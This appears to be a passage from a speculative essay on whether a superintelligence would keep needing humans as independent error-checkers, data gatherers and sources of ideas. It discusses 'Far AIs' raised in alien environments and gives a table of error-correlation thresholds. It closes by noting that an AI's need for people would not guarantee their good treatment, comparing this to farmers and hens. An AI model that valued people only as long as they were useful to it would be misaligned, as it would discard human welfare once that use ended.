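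No AI designed the human brain, which gives people one advantage as critics of AI, but their errors aren't fully independent of an AI's errors. Today's models learned from human writing and may have inherited human mistakes, while people who rely on AI pick up mistakes from it. A mind that developed without influence from people or AI might be a better check than a person.

### Minds raised elsewhere

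Edge's *Another Kind Of Diversity*, an essay from a 2015 collection on thinking machines, distinguishes "Close AIs", which think roughly as people do, from "Far AIs", which think in ways we can't fathom. It proposes creating Far AIs by placing them in foreign environments, such as the surface of the Moon or the bottom of an ocean trench. There they would have to deal with fine dust everywhere or water under enormous pressure, and would educate themselves without human guidance or contact.

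The essay's example is an old dispute about whether mathematicians discover their concepts or invent them for convenience. If a Far AI with very different problems arrived at the same concepts as people, that would be evidence against the view that people just invented them. The agreement would be weak evidence if the AI had read human textbooks.

The proposal is meant to benefit people, but a superintelligence could also use it to check its own thinking. Studying a real ocean trench avoids any mistakes about oceans that a designer might build into a simulated one, but learning in the real world takes time.

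Different surroundings also don't remove every shared influence. If all the Far AIs used the same learning algorithm, they might share its biases wherever they developed. The essay proposes safeguards on the AIs' attitudes towards people, which would be another common feature. A careful designer could also vary the algorithms and hardware. Nobody has shown that this would produce minds as independent as a superintelligence might want, but there is also no evidence that people would be more independent.

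### The accuracy threshold at each stage

A person's judgement improves an AI's estimate only if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is below the ratio of the AI's typical error to the person's. The same threshold applies to a crowd whose members all have the same error size and the same ρ, because averaging their answers doesn't change the covariance between their error and the AI's. Below the threshold, a crowd can help more than one person.

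The table gives illustrative cases. Its last two columns show the largest reduction in the AI's error variance if ρ is zero and people's errors have a correlation of 0.1 with one another.

| Stage | People's error relative to the AI's | ρ must be below | One person | Very large crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition | 2 times | 0.5 | 20% | 71% |
| Mature superintelligence | 10 times | 0.1 | 1% | 9% |
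| Further ahead | 100 times | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

In a transition period, when AI is better than people at many things but not all, human judgement can clearly be useful. At the error correlation of 0.22 that Byun and Wilder measured, human judgement would stop helping once people's typical error was more than about 4.5 times the AI's. That correlation might fall, because an AI that corrected the mistakes it had learned from people could be left with errors less like theirs.

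People would also collect much of the fresh data during the transition, because they run laboratories and repair instruments. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant estimates that going from a working humanoid robot to 100 million or a billion of them would take 10 to 20 years. The estimate is about physical work, and AI might speed up the manufacturing, but it suggests that people could remain useful for making observations after AI had surpassed them at thinking.

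*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* goes further and proposes that genuine novelty requires both AI's computing power and people who have bodies and something to lose. It cites itself as evidence, since its author wrote it with Claude. But it doesn't explain why producing a new idea would require having something to lose. AI systems' mathematical results in 2026 suggest that this isn't necessary, although people had posed the problems. The essay also acknowledges that AI may develop what it now lacks.

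For a mature superintelligence, the threshold is much harder to meet. But even if it were more accurate on average, people might still be better on a few kinds of question, as they were at recognising the danger to KataGo's ring of stones. The superintelligence would need to know which questions those were. It could then train on them, although this might not remove the weakness completely, as it didn't for KataGo.

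The threshold also applies only to estimates. An idea can be valuable even if its author is usually wrong. If one human suggestion in a million solves a problem that the AI would otherwise have missed, reading the suggestions is worthwhile when the solution justifies the effort of a million checks. A superintelligence could probably check each idea with little effort, which would make unreliable suggestions more worthwhile, whether they came from people or from randomly designed minds. People would therefore need to produce useful ideas that those minds rarely did.

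In the limiting case, a superintelligence would have drawn every conclusion its information supports and considered every approach a person could suggest. By definition, people's reasoning and variety would then add nothing. Their observations could still add information, because computation alone cannot determine what happened where the system had no instruments. But instruments could eventually cover most places. The remaining information would be about people themselves, and a superintelligence would need living people for that only if it wanted to know about them.

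### Need is not the same as good treatment

A commenter on Sotala's collection observed that an AI's need for people wouldn't guarantee people a good outcome. Soares and Yudkowsky point out that farmers need hens for their eggs, and farmers have bred and housed hens to produce as many eggs as possible at the lowest cost.

People who all lived in identical cells and heard only what an AI told them would soon have few independent ideas to add to what it already knew. An AI that needed their variety would therefore have a practical reason to let them live different lives and to avoid influencing their thinking. But that reason would apply only to as many people as the AI found useful, and it would disappear once the AI could get variety elsewhere using fewer resources.
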